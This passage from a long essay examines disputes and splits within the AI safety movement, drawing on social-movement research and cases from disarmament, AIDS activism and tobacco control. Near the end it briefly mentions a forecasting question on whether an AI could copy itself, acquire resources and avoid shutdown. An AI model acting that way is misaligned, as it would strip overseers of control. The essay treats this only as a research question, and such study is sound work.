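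He also expects the crowd to shift attention away from extinction. People turn out against data centres or for children's safety, and the laws they want may do nothing to prevent extinction. In a poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, which gives his view some support. Leicht admits that the inside approach leaves a wide gap between the few people who think they understand the problem and everyone else, and he says he has no solution to that.

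Social Change Lab argued in a 2025 report that AI safety advocacy had been slow, dominated by experts and cut off from public energy. AI changes quickly and unpredictably, and the group thought a social movement might respond faster than a policy institute and put pressure on companies and politicians that experts can't. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report and worked on the M25 survey, told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from having many groups using different tactics toward a shared goal. She accepts that a radical flank can harm a whole movement, particularly if it turns violent. She also thinks technical people underestimate how much the public can understand.

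Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues more bluntly that Congress will eventually pass an AI bill, and that the organised groups that take part will shape it. If safety advocates stay away, the bill won't include their concerns. On this view, the Seismic poll is a reason to join a coalition, because a cause that everyone ranks last will achieve little alone.

An early trial of the coalition approach came on 20 October 2026, when the non-profit Irreplaceable organised walkouts in 50 American cities and on college campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions had founded it that summer. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI, with signs about water, data centres and unelected big technology companies. The signs fit Leicht's prediction that extinction would vanish from the placards. But whatever their reasons,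 the protesters were demanding a freeze on AI development, which many safety advocates also want. The small crowd in San Francisco is more awkward for Social Change Lab, because a mass movement needs far more people.

I would put more weight on Leicht's worry about proposals than on his worry about association.

### How far the research applies to AI

A confrontational group can help a moderate one by contrast only if people have heard of the moderate one. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil activists climbed the motorway gantries, and in the experiments, everyone read about the moderates straight after the radicals. AI safety has no household names. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, says most of the public's response to the field is "Who are you guys?" Many people will first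 hear of anyone who worries about superintelligence through a report of a blockade or a petrol bomb, and the names PauseAI and Stop AI make the two groups easy to confuse.

Officials and journalists who cover AI know the groups better, so a confrontational group is more likely to make a moderate one look reasonable to them. They also matter more in the short run. But the moderates they turn to may not be the ones the protesters intended. PauseAI looks moderate beside Stop AI and radical beside the Center for AI Safety. A senator alarmed by blockades might decide that the sensible person to listen to is Amodei, who wants compulsory testing but calls a pause undesirable. The protesters would then have helped a moderate while making the pause they wanted less likely.

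Many moderate AI safety advocates work for the companies that Stop AI blockades, whereas civil rights moderates generally didn't work for the governments they were trying to change. Outside pressure could strengthen these employees if managers would rather make concessions to their own alignment team than to protesters. But the protesters would have to be able to disrupt the company, and 20 people with a padlock can't disrupt OpenAI much.

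Threats are different because they may frighten potential allies. The staff who hid their badges in November 2025 presumably included researchers who share the protesters' fears. PauseAI has reason to care how they feel, because its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers used to work in the industry. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues that many people at the companies feel trapped in a race they can't stop. Some of them might resign or speak publicly if campaigners made that easier. No study of radical flanks has looked at employees of the target, so any estimate of how blockades affect them is a guess, but fear of protesters seems unlikely to make a researcher join them.

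## How disagreement turns into hostility and splits

In February 2024, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and the founders of Stop AI parted over a plan to break the law outside OpenAI, though they all wanted to halt AI development. Most disagreements among safety advocates don't end in a split. People argue for years about the odds of a treaty, for example, and keep working together. Sociologists have tried for about sixty years to explain why only some disagreements turn into feuds or splits, but nearly all their evidence comes from older movements.

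### What campaigners argue about

Robert Benford counted 51 disputes in the American nuclear disarmament movement and sorted them into three types. Diagnostic disputes are about the problem, including who or what is to blame for it. Prognostic disputes are about the remedy. Resonance disputes are about how to present the problem and the remedy so that people respond. According to EBSCO's *Framing Theory*, a message resonates when people can understand it and relate to it.

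In the 1980s, groups in Austin, Texas, that all opposed the arms race had a diagnostic dispute about whether to campaign on its underlying causes. Campaigners who disagreed about whether to demand a freeze or complete disarmament had a prognostic dispute. A dispute was about resonance if two people both wanted to get rid of a missile and argued only about how pouring blood on it would look on the evening news. In practice the types overlap. A campaigner who says a slogan will put people off may really object to the policy behind it, so any count of disputes by type depends a good deal on the judgment of the person classifying them.

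Groups at the radical and moderate extremes had the most conflict, both with each other and among their own members, according to Kretschmer's summary of Benford's findings. Absolute beliefs may be part of the reason. Kretschmer cites research on pacifists who rejected force in all circumstances, often for religious reasons, and so could not accept the compromises that more practical campaigners wanted. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to help build superintelligence is in a similar position, since no improvement in Anthropic's safety policy would make helping acceptable to them.

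### Membership rules

In 1966 the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that an organisation's rules for members affect how often it splits. As Ghaziani and Kretschmer explain, an exclusive organisation puts new members through a long trial period, expects them to accept its principles and leaders, and discourages them from joining anything else. An inclusive organisation asks little of its members and lets them belong to other groups. Zald and Ash expected inclusive organisations to be "split-resistant", because a member who disagrees can spend more time in those other groups. A member who disagrees in an exclusive organisation has to submit or leave, often with friends who feel the same way.

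Groups that are easy to join can still fall apart. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a leading American group against the Vietnam War, encouraged all its members to take part in decisions, which worked badly once it had many members who disagreed. The Clamshell Alliance, which organised mass occupations of a nuclear construction site in New Hampshire, fell apart for similar reasons. Kretschmer thinks consensus can work in a small group whose members know and trust one another. Newcomers bring different values and don't have those friendships, so seeking consensus begins to prolong arguments it would once have settled.

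### Outside pressure

Until the 1990s most researchers blamed splits on bad management. Deborah Balser looked for influences outside the organisations, comparing Students for a Democratic Society, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the environmental group Earth First! and the American Federation of Labor. She identified four: political opportunities, attempts by the authorities to control a group, the supply of money and publicity, and relations with other organisations.

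Pressure can split a group by forcing it to choose between strategies. As hope of ending the Vietnam War through ordinary politics faded, one wing of SDS became more willing to throw rocks at the police, which its opponents said would only alienate the public. SNCC had a similar experience in 1964, when the Democratic Party refused to replace Mississippi's all-white delegation with the delegates SNCC backed. Many members lost faith in white liberals, and two years later the committee voted to exclude its white members.

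Good news can also split a movement. In 1935 a new law made it much easier to form unions in American factories. Some leaders of the American Federation of Labor (AFL) wanted to recruit factory workers immediately, while others wanted to protect the older unions of skilled craftsmen. The AFL eventually expelled the unions that had gone ahead with recruiting.

Earth First! shows how internal and outside causes can combine. Dave Foreman and a few friends founded it in 1980 after giving up on respectable lobbying. Its members found ultimate political meaning in wilderness, according to Lee (1995) in *Earth First!*, and were willing to break the law to protect it. They modelled the group on a hunter-gatherer tribe because they believed people who organised like a corporation would start to think like one. Lee notes that tribal institutions were "not entirely practicable".

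By the late 1980s a newer wing of Earth First! in northern California, led by the union organiser Judi Bari, wanted to work with loggers. In 1990 it gave up tree spiking, the practice of hammering metal into trees to damage saws, which can injure the people using them. An undercover FBI agent had joined activists in Arizona, and in 1989 the FBI arrested Foreman on conspiracy charges. He left Earth First! the following year, unhappy with its turn to the left. The FBI made illegal tactics more dangerous for everyone and gave members reason to suspect one another, though it didn't cause the disagreement over whether to befriend loggers.

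### The Rainbow Movement

The Czech environmental group Hnutí Duha (Rainbow Movement) is a useful case because its circumstances changed quickly. Czechoslovakia's communist government fell in 1989, and environmentalists who had been dissidents became officials. They set up the country's first environment ministry and invited campaigners to regular meetings there, which people called the "green parliament". Money came from the state and foreign foundations. By 1990 several hundred environmental groups had appeared.

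The 1992 election brought in a free-market government under Václav Klaus. He removed environmentalists from their posts, called one former minister an "eco-fascist" and described sustainable development as a "bizarre, leftist invention". With prices rising, many Czechs came to agree that environmental protest was an obstacle to growth. In January 1995 the security service put several environmental groups on a list of subversive organisations. State funding stopped, and foreign foundations moved their money further east.

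Differences over ideas within the Rainbow Movement mattered little while ministers were friendly and grants were plentiful. Under a hostile government, the movement had to decide what kind of organisation to be, and its members disagreed. In 1997 some of them left over this disagreement and founded Nesehnutí (Independent Social Ecological Movement), which campaigned on human rights as well as the environment.

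This account rests largely on interviews that a sociologist conducted with 25 members of the two groups between 2000 and 2006. People who have been through a split may prefer to blame the government rather than one another, especially several years later. The sequence of events fits Balser's argument well, but a comparison with Czech groups that faced the same government and stayed together would test it much better.

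### Splits in good times

Kretschmer argues that splits are also common when a movement is popular and has plenty of money. Members have less reason to settle their differences if those who leave can easily find donors and recruits for a new group. The original organisation usually survives, so outsiders hardly notice. David Brower's split with the Sierra Club fits this pattern. He founded Friends of the Earth just as public interest in the environment was rising.

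When a movement is shrinking, people look for someone to blame, and old disagreements get more attention. Kretschmer cites a study of British campaigners against nuclear weapons which found that they had disagreed about policy and strategy from the beginning, but that the disagreements became much more visible once the movement declined. Victory can also expose disagreements, because people who cared only about the issue just settled leave, and those who remain discover that they want different things next.

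The Rainbow Movement split when money was short, which looks like a counterexample to the theory that groups split when money is plentiful. Both accounts could be right, since plentiful money makes it easier to leave and scarcity makes it more unpleasant to stay. But a theory that predicts splits in both conditions is hard to disprove. More usefully, it predicts that a split when money is plentiful should usually leave two working organisations, while a split when money is short is more likely to leave none.

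### Gamson's 53 groups

William Gamson made the best-known attempt to find out whether splits do harm. He sampled 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and recorded how they organised, what tactics they used and whether they got what they wanted. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) counts 49% of them as successful, meaning that they won most or all of the new advantages they sought.

Groups that split did worse. Successful groups also tended to be centralised and bureaucratic, and to make a single demand. Centralised groups were better at avoiding splits. Fuller gives the usual explanation that splits do harm because factions compete for the same resources and spend time fighting each other instead of their opponents.

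Other sociologists then spent more than a decade reanalysing Gamson's data, which he had published in full. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, used methods that could weigh several causes at once. They found that groups did better with many strong alliances and usually failed when they tried to replace or destroy established groups. Avoiding splits still helped, but mattered less than either of these, according to Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*. Jack Goldstone's conclusion was harder to reconcile with Gamson's. He found that a group's organisation and tactics made no difference to when it succeeded, but that national crises did. A 1992 reanalysis tested three versions of the data, Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's changes and one with new changes, and again linked splits to failure.

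So the association is fairly robust, but it doesn't show that splits cause failure. Groups that are already failing may be more likely to split, and outside conditions could cause both. Suppose that of 100 groups, half face a friendly government and half a hostile one, and that splitting has no effect at all on success:

| Government | Groups that split | Successes among them | Groups that stayed together | Successes among them |
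|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 10 | 7 (70%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Hostile | 30 | 9 (30%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 40 | 16 (40%) | 60 | 34 (57%) |

Splitting has no effect in this invented example, but the bottom row alone makes it look harmful. Researchers could correct for this statistically if they had a good measure of how hostile each government was. With only 53 groups spread over 145 years, they can't adjust for much.

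Another problem Giugni describes is that the groups are not independent of one another. Many were trade unions, and a union's chances depend partly on how other unions are doing. When the AFL split, for example, the two rival federations competed for recruits, and American union membership roughly quadrupled in the ten years after 1935. The new law and the war probably explain most of that growth, but the split clearly didn't stop it.

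### From estimates to accusations

Advocates of a pause and people inside AI companies usually start by disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is, whether governments could agree to stop, and how much a careful company can achieve. Several of these disagreements have since become arguments about character, as disagreements with Matthew Myers did during the tobacco talks.

In October 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of "lying for personal gain". Leahy had by then turned from publishing models to campaigning against superintelligence. The two said they kept meeting people who privately thought all progress towards superhuman AI should stop, but who publicly supported milder measures to seem reasonable. They complained that, as a result, people had often told them they held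 a minority view. Their definition of lying included hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people. They called Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the idea of scaling policies, "the loudest silence".

Christiano published his own view the same day, apparently by coincidence. He supported scaling policies, but wrote that a long, well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk considerably further if the world were united behind it. Others defended people like him. One commenter pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most people at the companies and at Open Philanthropy really held the views Leahy and Gabe thought they were hiding, and worried that "genuine disagreement" would start to look like secret dishonesty.

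Leahy and Gabe had some evidence. Sam Altman had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. When a senator quoted this to him in May 2023 and then asked about jobs, Altman talked about jobs. Pressed to name his worst fear, he said the industry might cause "significant harm to the world". These answers were evasive, but they are evidence about a chief executive, and Leahy and Gabe used the same word for researchers who supported a compromise.

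Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, made a milder charge in the autumn of 2025, writing that the community had split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because it thinks someone will build it anyway, and Camp B doesn't want to race. In 2023 members of both camps had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Tegmark thought his institute's new call for a ban separated them, since he had invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign and none did. He accepted that people's employers didn't neatly predict their camp. Someone at a top company had told him they would sign if they didn't fear the effect on their career.

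An effective altruist who shared the essay was dismayed to conclude that most of the movement was in Camp A, and wrote that they no longer really considered themselves part of it. Another member replied with a poll of the movement's online forum. Of 39 voters, 13% wanted human-level AI never to be built, 26% wanted some kind of immediate pause, and 21% wanted a pause if AI crossed a particular threshold. Only 5% wanted to speed up AI at a safe American company. The person who had shared the essay answered that the voters had no money or power, and that the people who did had investments in Anthropic.

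A poll of 39 volunteers is very weak evidence, but it illustrates the problem with dividing advocates into two camps. Neither camp fits someone who would pause at a threshold, or Scott Alexander, who prefers a global pause and supports careful companies only as a fallback. Sorting people this way turns a disagreement about probabilities into a question of whose side they are on.

Elmore had been an effective altruist herself and had worked at the research group Rethink Priorities before she led PauseAI US. She came to believe that effective altruists assumed AI safety meant staying on good terms with the companies. She thought they dismissed a pause because they would lose access and reputation by supporting it, and because technical research carried the most prestige. In her view, those who tried to change the industry from within were "quickly captured" and then helped one another rationalise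 it.

The effective altruist arguing with Elmore offered what they called a more mundane explanation. They said people disagreed about a few facts, such as how the public would receive a pause movement and how much safety work anyone could do inside a company, and that different conclusions were unsurprising given so much uncertainty. The effective altruist also asked Elmore for figures on what PauseAI had achieved and at what cost. Elmore replied that these looked like simple questions of fact only to someone who had already accepted the movement's assumptions.

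In the same conversation, the effective altruist complained that PauseAI protesters had interrupted a talk and called the head of a leading effective altruist organisation a murderer. The effective altruist withdrew the complaint after checking with a friend, because the protesters were from Stop AI. Elmore said that Stop AI had basically stolen her group's name.

### The exchange of April 2026

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, told someone on X that effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have had a good effect on AI risk. When asked why, he wrote a short explanation and then decided to post it more prominently. He said effective altruists tended to be "extremely strategic and game-playing" about what they said in public. He attributed a "strange and perverse set of views" to Dario Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". He said they demanded proof that alignment was impossible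 before they would worry, but also proof that governments could cooperate before they would try cooperation.

Alexander replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, had said publicly that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI development. Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going really badly. Alexander argued that if these men didn't call the situation hopeless, it was because they didn't think it was. He said MIRI was badly placed to complain about companies that race, because it had introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor and helped to interest Altman and Elon Musk in AI. He also accused MIRI and some PauseAI people of trying to sabotage everyone else's strategies to force people into theirs, and worried that any support he gave them would go into "knifing other safety advocates".

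Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought both of them were wrong about other people's motives. He guessed that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours talking to the Open Philanthropy staff he was describing, and he called most of the post a caricature. But he also told Alexander that the critics sincerely thought the other strategies were bad, or that the people pursuing them were corrupt, and had no plan to sabotage anyone.

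Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he meant to and for blurring several groups together, but still thought much of his broader criticism of effective altruist culture was correct. Alexander accepted most of what Shlegeris said. He took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists, and mostly agreed that he should limit his objections to PauseAI, Bensinger and a few others. Another participant insisted that Bensinger's description did fit Anthropic's leaders and the heads of two major effective altruist organisations.

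### Which explanations fit

Most of these arguments are about how to talk to the public, so in Benford's terms they are about resonance. Bensinger thinks experts who choose their words for effect have left society badly informed. Alexander thinks MIRI's bluntness drove people away, and says he often meets readers who took the danger seriously only after someone else explained it. Disputes like this easily become personal, because each side thinks the other damages the cause every time it speaks.

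A charge of dishonesty is also unusually hard to resolve. Two people who disagree about the odds of a treaty can point to new evidence, but once one suspects the other of hiding a belief, the other's denial no longer counts for much. Shlegeris noticed that if Open Philanthropy's staff held the views Bensinger described but denied it, people would have to judge them by private evidence and guesses about their actions.

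Kretschmer's account of growth also fits well. The number of people worried about AI has risen sharply since 2023, and many of the newcomers have no old friendships with the people they criticise. There has been enough money and interest for Elmore to run her own organisation and for Stop AI's founders to start another. But the money is unusually concentrated, and a group that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) declines to support can't easily find a comparable funder. This concentration could create resentment even in a boom. It could also discourage criticism, though nobody knows how much.

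Critics often say that funding and jobs change what people believe. The American feminist movement has a precedent for divided loyalties. When the National Organization for Women backed an equal rights amendment that would have invalidated special protections for women workers, many members with ties to trade unions left because the unions had long fought for those protections. AI safety has many similar ties. One participant in the April exchange guessed that more than half of effective altruism's safety talent, weighted by ability, worked at Anthropic. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that Anthropic changed these people's minds, since people who already believed in working from inside would be the most likely to apply. Tegmark's story of the frightened employee is better evidence that a job can keep someone quiet, but it is a secondhand account of one person.

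Friendship could make hostility either more or less likely. The sociologist Georg Simmel thought that people with a lot in common often treat each other worse than strangers do, and Alexander and Bensinger had plainly been through parts of their argument many times before. Shlegeris's remark about the 40 hours suggests the opposite, that Bensinger was unfair to people he hardly knew. The later dispute over SURA involved some of the same people and equally large stakes but was mostly about plans rather than honesty, so shared history doesn't make accusations inevitable.

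Balser's emphasis on the authorities applies less here because, as far as anyone knows, the police have not infiltrated effective altruism. The outside pressure comes mainly from the speed of AI development. Kretschmer observes that activists fear wasting their only chance on a wrong choice, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years have more reason than most to fear this. AI companies also offer access in return for good behaviour, much as friendly officials do. Kretschmer notes that the same kind of offer divided the nuclear freeze movement, where moderates lobbied Congress politely while radicals hammered on weapons with household tools.

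Membership rules probably explain why so much hostility has produced so few formal splits. People can take part in AI safety or effective altruism without formally joining, so they can't be expelled, and those who become disillusioned just stop using the name. PauseAI US, however, requires volunteers to obey the law, and it broke with Stop AI's founders over that rule. That one split is only a limited test of Zald and Ash's claim that groups with stricter membership rules are more likely to split.

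Nobody has counted disputes among AI safety advocates as Benford did for the disarmament movement. The quarrels people remember took place on X and public forums, where angry posts spread further than polite ones, while disagreements that colleagues settled in private left no record. A researcher could learn more by asking a few hundred advocates every year how great they think the danger is, who pays them, who their friends are and whom they trust. The answers might show whether people change their opinions after they change jobs, or start to distrust each other before they disagree.

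## How such disputes end

People in the older movements seldom settled disputes about strategy by persuading each other. The tobacco campaigners had no deal left to argue about once the Senate bill failed, and the Sierra Club's fight over Diablo Canyon mattered much less after the plant opened. Disputes can also end in friendlier ways, but that requires more of the people involved.

| How the dispute ends | What that requires | Example |
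|---|---|---|
| A minimal shared demand | Words that everyone reads the same way, and agreement on which amendments would ruin them | Ranchers and pacifists opposing the MX missile |
| Division of labour | Each side thinks the other does no serious harm | SANE and the Committee for Non-Violent Action |
| Merger | Programmes that have grown alike, and leaders willing to share power | SANE and the Freeze Campaign |
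| Separation | Enough money and recruits for two groups | Friends of the Earth leaving the Sierra Club |
| Outside events | Something that removes the choice, whether or not anyone has changed their mind | The failure of the 1998 tobacco bill |
| No ending | Nothing | Step-by-step arms control against a ban |

Agreement on a minimal demand is the easiest of these endings to fake, because advocates can endorse the same wording while disagreeing about what it means. The joint letter that Koop and Kessler released in 1998 failed partly because its signatories never agreed on what counted as immunity for tobacco companies.

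Mergers tend to come late. The American Federation of Labor (AFL) reunited in 1955 with the CIO, the rival federation that its expelled unions had founded about twenty years earlier. Van Dyke and Amos (2017) note in their research review, *Social movement coalitions*, that the AFL did so only after broadening its policy goals to resemble the CIO's.

An AI safety advocate who thinks Anthropic is helping to bring about a catastrophe can't regard a friend's job there as a useful share of the work. That advocate won't accept the seemingly obvious division of labour, in which some people protest and others work inside the companies.

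### Which alliances last

In sociology, a coalition is a group of separate organisations that pool their resources for a shared goal. In *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement*, Staggenborg (1986) used documents and interviews to study how American abortion-rights groups worked together. The groups cooperated when they faced a serious threat, such as cuts to public funding for abortions, or saw a good chance of winning. Both situations bring in donations, so groups compete less for money. They compete more again once the threat or opportunity passes.

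The two main coalitions in the American movement against the Iraq war, United for Peace and Justice and the more radical ANSWER, organised a large march together in September 2005 and then fell out. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* (Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas, 2008) combines surveys of protesters with a map of the ties between organisations. The two coalitions' protests drew crowds that were demographically much the same but differed in political attitudes and level of commitment. The split weakened ties between the former partners, but groups that had stayed out of the quarrel could act as go-betweens, which limited the damage.

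The election of a president its members liked hurt the antiwar movement much more. Heaney and Rojas continued their surveys until 2010 and questioned more than 10,000 people, according to Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*. Many Democrats stopped coming to protests after Barack Obama won, although American troops were still fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. United for Peace and Justice collapsed, and the smaller groups that remained became more radical. Surveys taken at protests can't directly show why other people stayed home, and the recession may have kept some of them away. Still, the result suggests that a shared fear may not be enough to hold an alliance together.

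Van Dyke and Amos find that groups need a shared outlook mainly when they work closely together. In the late nineteenth century, American farmers, temperance advocates and consumer groups all campaigned for pure food. The farmers blamed big business in the East, while the temperance advocates thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol. They could cooperate without settling this disagreement because they rarely had to write anything together.

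Coalitions also last longer if some people belong to more than one member group and if someone pays for the office. One alliance of trade unions and environmentalists in Wisconsin survived for ten years, largely because the unions provided staff and equipment, and collapsed as that support declined. Most of this research consists of case studies, though, which offer sensible advice but don't estimate how likely a coalition is to succeed. Van Dyke and Amos say that few scholars have examined what makes a coalition succeed.

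### ACT UP and the Treatment Action Group

Activists in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) in 1987. At first the same people both protested and studied the science. In October 1988 more than a thousand activists besieged the FDA. Later that month the agency announced faster procedures for drugs against deadly diseases, though officials had already been working on them. The next year activists pushed their way into the opening ceremony of an international AIDS conference in Montreal. They also brought a fifteen-page plan for treatment research. The activist Peter Staley recalls in POZ that the plan impressed researchers at the conference.

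Officials soon gave activists seats on their committees, and ACT UP's members began to argue about the value of that access. Some thought the treatment specialists had grown too close to the scientists and neglected women and people of colour. In 1991 some of these critics proposed that ACT UP stop meeting government officials for six months. Members had also fought over a trial that gave the drug AZT to pregnant women. Some wanted to stop the trial because they thought it treated the women as mere carriers of their babies. In 1994 the trial found that AZT cut HIV transmission to the baby by about two thirds.

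In January 1992 about a dozen people left ACT UP to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). Harrington, one of the founders, writes in *A Peek Back at TAG's First Year* (2002) that infighting had got in the way of their work. *ACT-UP and the AIDS Crisis*, a more hostile account, describes "wealthy and influential" members leaving to start an invitation-only group. These descriptions could both be accurate, since the founders may have restricted membership to avoid more infighting.

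The Treatment Action Group (TAG) kept protesting after the split. Five days later, eight members chained themselves to trucks outside the drug company Astra over the price of a drug for an AIDS-related infection, according to the group's chronology. But Harrington thought such stunts were losing their effect. Over the next few months he and a colleague, Gregg Gonsalves, gathered information on every AIDS grant and programme at the National Institutes of Health. They found eighteen institutes spending almost $800 million a year without an overall plan. TAG then recruited scientists who would support reform, because most of the institutes' directors opposed it. In 1993 Congress gave a central office the power to plan and budget the research.

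The protesters had successes too. Women in ACT UP had campaigned for years against the official definition of AIDS, which left out many of the illnesses HIV caused in women. The government added cervical cancer and several other conditions to the definition in January 1993. In 1999 ACT UP members heckled Vice President Al Gore about American trade pressure on South Africa, which wanted cheaper AIDS drugs, and the United States backed down within months.

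Harrington gives TAG much of the credit for tripling the research budget in ten years and for making companies study protease inhibitors, then a new class of drugs, faster and more reliably. He is not a neutral source, and the companies had their own reasons to develop those drugs. But the record supports letting two groups do different jobs, because the people who heckled Gore probably would not have spent months reading grant files, and TAG probably could not have persuaded institute directors by shouting at them.

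AIDS activists kept arguing about strategy after they separated. In 1994 TAG asked the FDA to require a larger trial before approving the first protease inhibitor, and other activists accused it of keeping a drug from dying people. But AIDS activists had an advantage that AI safety advocates lack. None of them thought that medical research might kill everyone, so if TAG helped scientists work faster, the protesters benefited too. An alignment researcher who helps Anthropic may be speeding up the AI development that PauseAI fears.

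### E-cigarettes

Better evidence may not settle disputes among safety advocates, though some of them hope it eventually will. Tobacco-control advocates still disagree about e-cigarettes, despite having much better evidence about them than anyone has about superintelligence.

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, without burning tobacco. Supporters see them as harm reduction, like giving clean needles to people who inject drugs. Derek Yach, who helped create the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, came to think he had missed perhaps the greatest opportunity to save lives. He later led a foundation that took money from Philip Morris International. He tells GBH's *To vape or not to vape?* (2025) that his former colleagues have "excommunicated" him. Mike Cummings has testified against tobacco companies more than 200 times, but says that people in tobacco control shun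 him too.

The latest large review, Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* (August 2026), covers 80 studies and 29,861 adults who smoked. In the most important comparison, which included 11 studies and 4,114 people, e-cigarettes helped more people quit for at least six months than patches or gum did. Of every 100 people who try to quit with e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 might succeed, compared with 6 using nicotine replacement. The reviewers are confident that e-cigarettes work better. They found no evidence of serious short-term harm but want longer and larger trials. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to updated review looking at vaping for smoking cessation* (2026), the epidemiologist John Britton concludes that services for smokers should promote vaping.

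WHO (2025) had advised the opposite nine months earlier. Several Cochrane reviews had already reached much the same result by then. WHO told smokers to use methods such as nicotine replacement instead of "consumer products that are designed to sustain addiction". Its director-general said there was no evidence that the new products had a net benefit for public health.

Both sides could be right, because the net effect also depends on teenagers. If a million smokers tried to quit with e-cigarettes instead of patches, roughly 20,000 to 40,000 more of them would succeed, by Cochrane's figures. If selling e-cigarettes so widely also led 50,000 teenagers to start smoking, the country would end up with more smokers. If it kept 50,000 teenagers from starting, the benefit would more than double. Trials on adult smokers can't show which effect e-cigarettes have on teenagers.

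*Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies and found mixed evidence. Young people who vape are more likely to start smoking later, but they may be people who would have smoked anyway. At the population level, 15 of 21 studies linked easier access to e-cigarettes with less youth smoking, though three of those 15 results were not statistically significant. Two studies led by the same researcher used the same survey of American teenagers but had opposing results. The first found less smoking among final-year students where states banned e-cigarette sales to minors, and the second found more smoking where states taxed e-cigarettes. Begh and colleagues rated the overall evidence as very uncertain.

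Even with perfect data on smoking, people would still disagree about nicotine. WHO estimates that more than 15 million children aged 13 to 15 use e-cigarettes. Someone who thinks that addicting a child is bad in itself will object even if none of these children ever smokes, while a doctor who treats smokers with lung cancer may think the harm is worth accepting to reduce smoking.

Distrust makes these disputes harder to discuss. Cigarette companies once sold filters and low-tar brands as safer, and Tim McAfee, who used to run the American government's office on smoking, told GBH that every such product had turned out to be "an unutterable scam". The companies have also tried to divide their opponents. *E-Cigarettes* (Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues, 2019) describes Project Sunrise, a plan that Philip Morris ran from 1994 to 2006 to exploit differences of opinion among anti-smoking campaigners.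 People who know about it may suspect that a colleague who praises e-cigarettes is helping the plan. That suspicion is a poor reason to doubt the Cochrane review, which Cancer Research UK funded.

Weishaar and colleagues also found that the two sides agreed more than they realised. They examined what 90 health organisations told the Scottish government about a proposed law and interviewed 18 people involved. Interviewees described colleagues as vicious and tribal. Yet 84 of the 90 organisations wanted to ban sales to under-18s, and 76 wanted to restrict advertising. They disagreed seriously only about vaping in public places, which 54 wanted to ban and 11 did not. One public health professional couldn't remember anyone trying to write a joint statement.

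The dispute over e-cigarettes may have harmed smokers. *Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes* reports that most American smokers now believe vaping is at least as dangerous as smoking, which almost no expert on either side believes.

### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence joint statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said a long list of proposals would have diluted the message.

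The statement showed that serious people would publicly warn of extinction from AI, which made it much harder to dismiss that fear as one only outsiders held. Two months earlier, many journalists had treated the call for a six-month pause as eccentric. In September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the statement in her annual address.

The sentence proposed no policy, so it couldn't settle any dispute about policy. A signatory could go on to build superintelligence, lobby against regulation or campaign for a ban without contradicting it. Its drafters knew this, and they would have gathered far fewer signatures if they had endorsed one of those courses. But readers could easily mistake it for a broader agreement.

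### Debates that look for cruxes

Some advocates have tried to find and test the beliefs their disagreements depend on. In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI would improve gradually or in sudden leaps. The question matters for strategy because gradual progress would give governments more warning. They had trouble finding near-term events on which their predictions differed, but eventually settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for schoolchildren, by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

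Yudkowsky won his bet with Paul Christiano when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. He had given this about twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. That evidence is useful, but it took almost four years to arrive, and a person could accept it and still disagree with him about whether to work at Anthropic.

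In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would show that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

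The sceptics in that project were not safety advocates, so people with the same aims might do better. But they may also do worse than they hope, because the project dealt only with the size of the danger, and advocates disagree about what governments and companies will do as well. Debates seem most useful for clearing up misunderstandings. The April 2026 exchange between Rob Bensinger and Scott Alexander cleared up a few, though neither changed his strategy.

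### Working on the same bills

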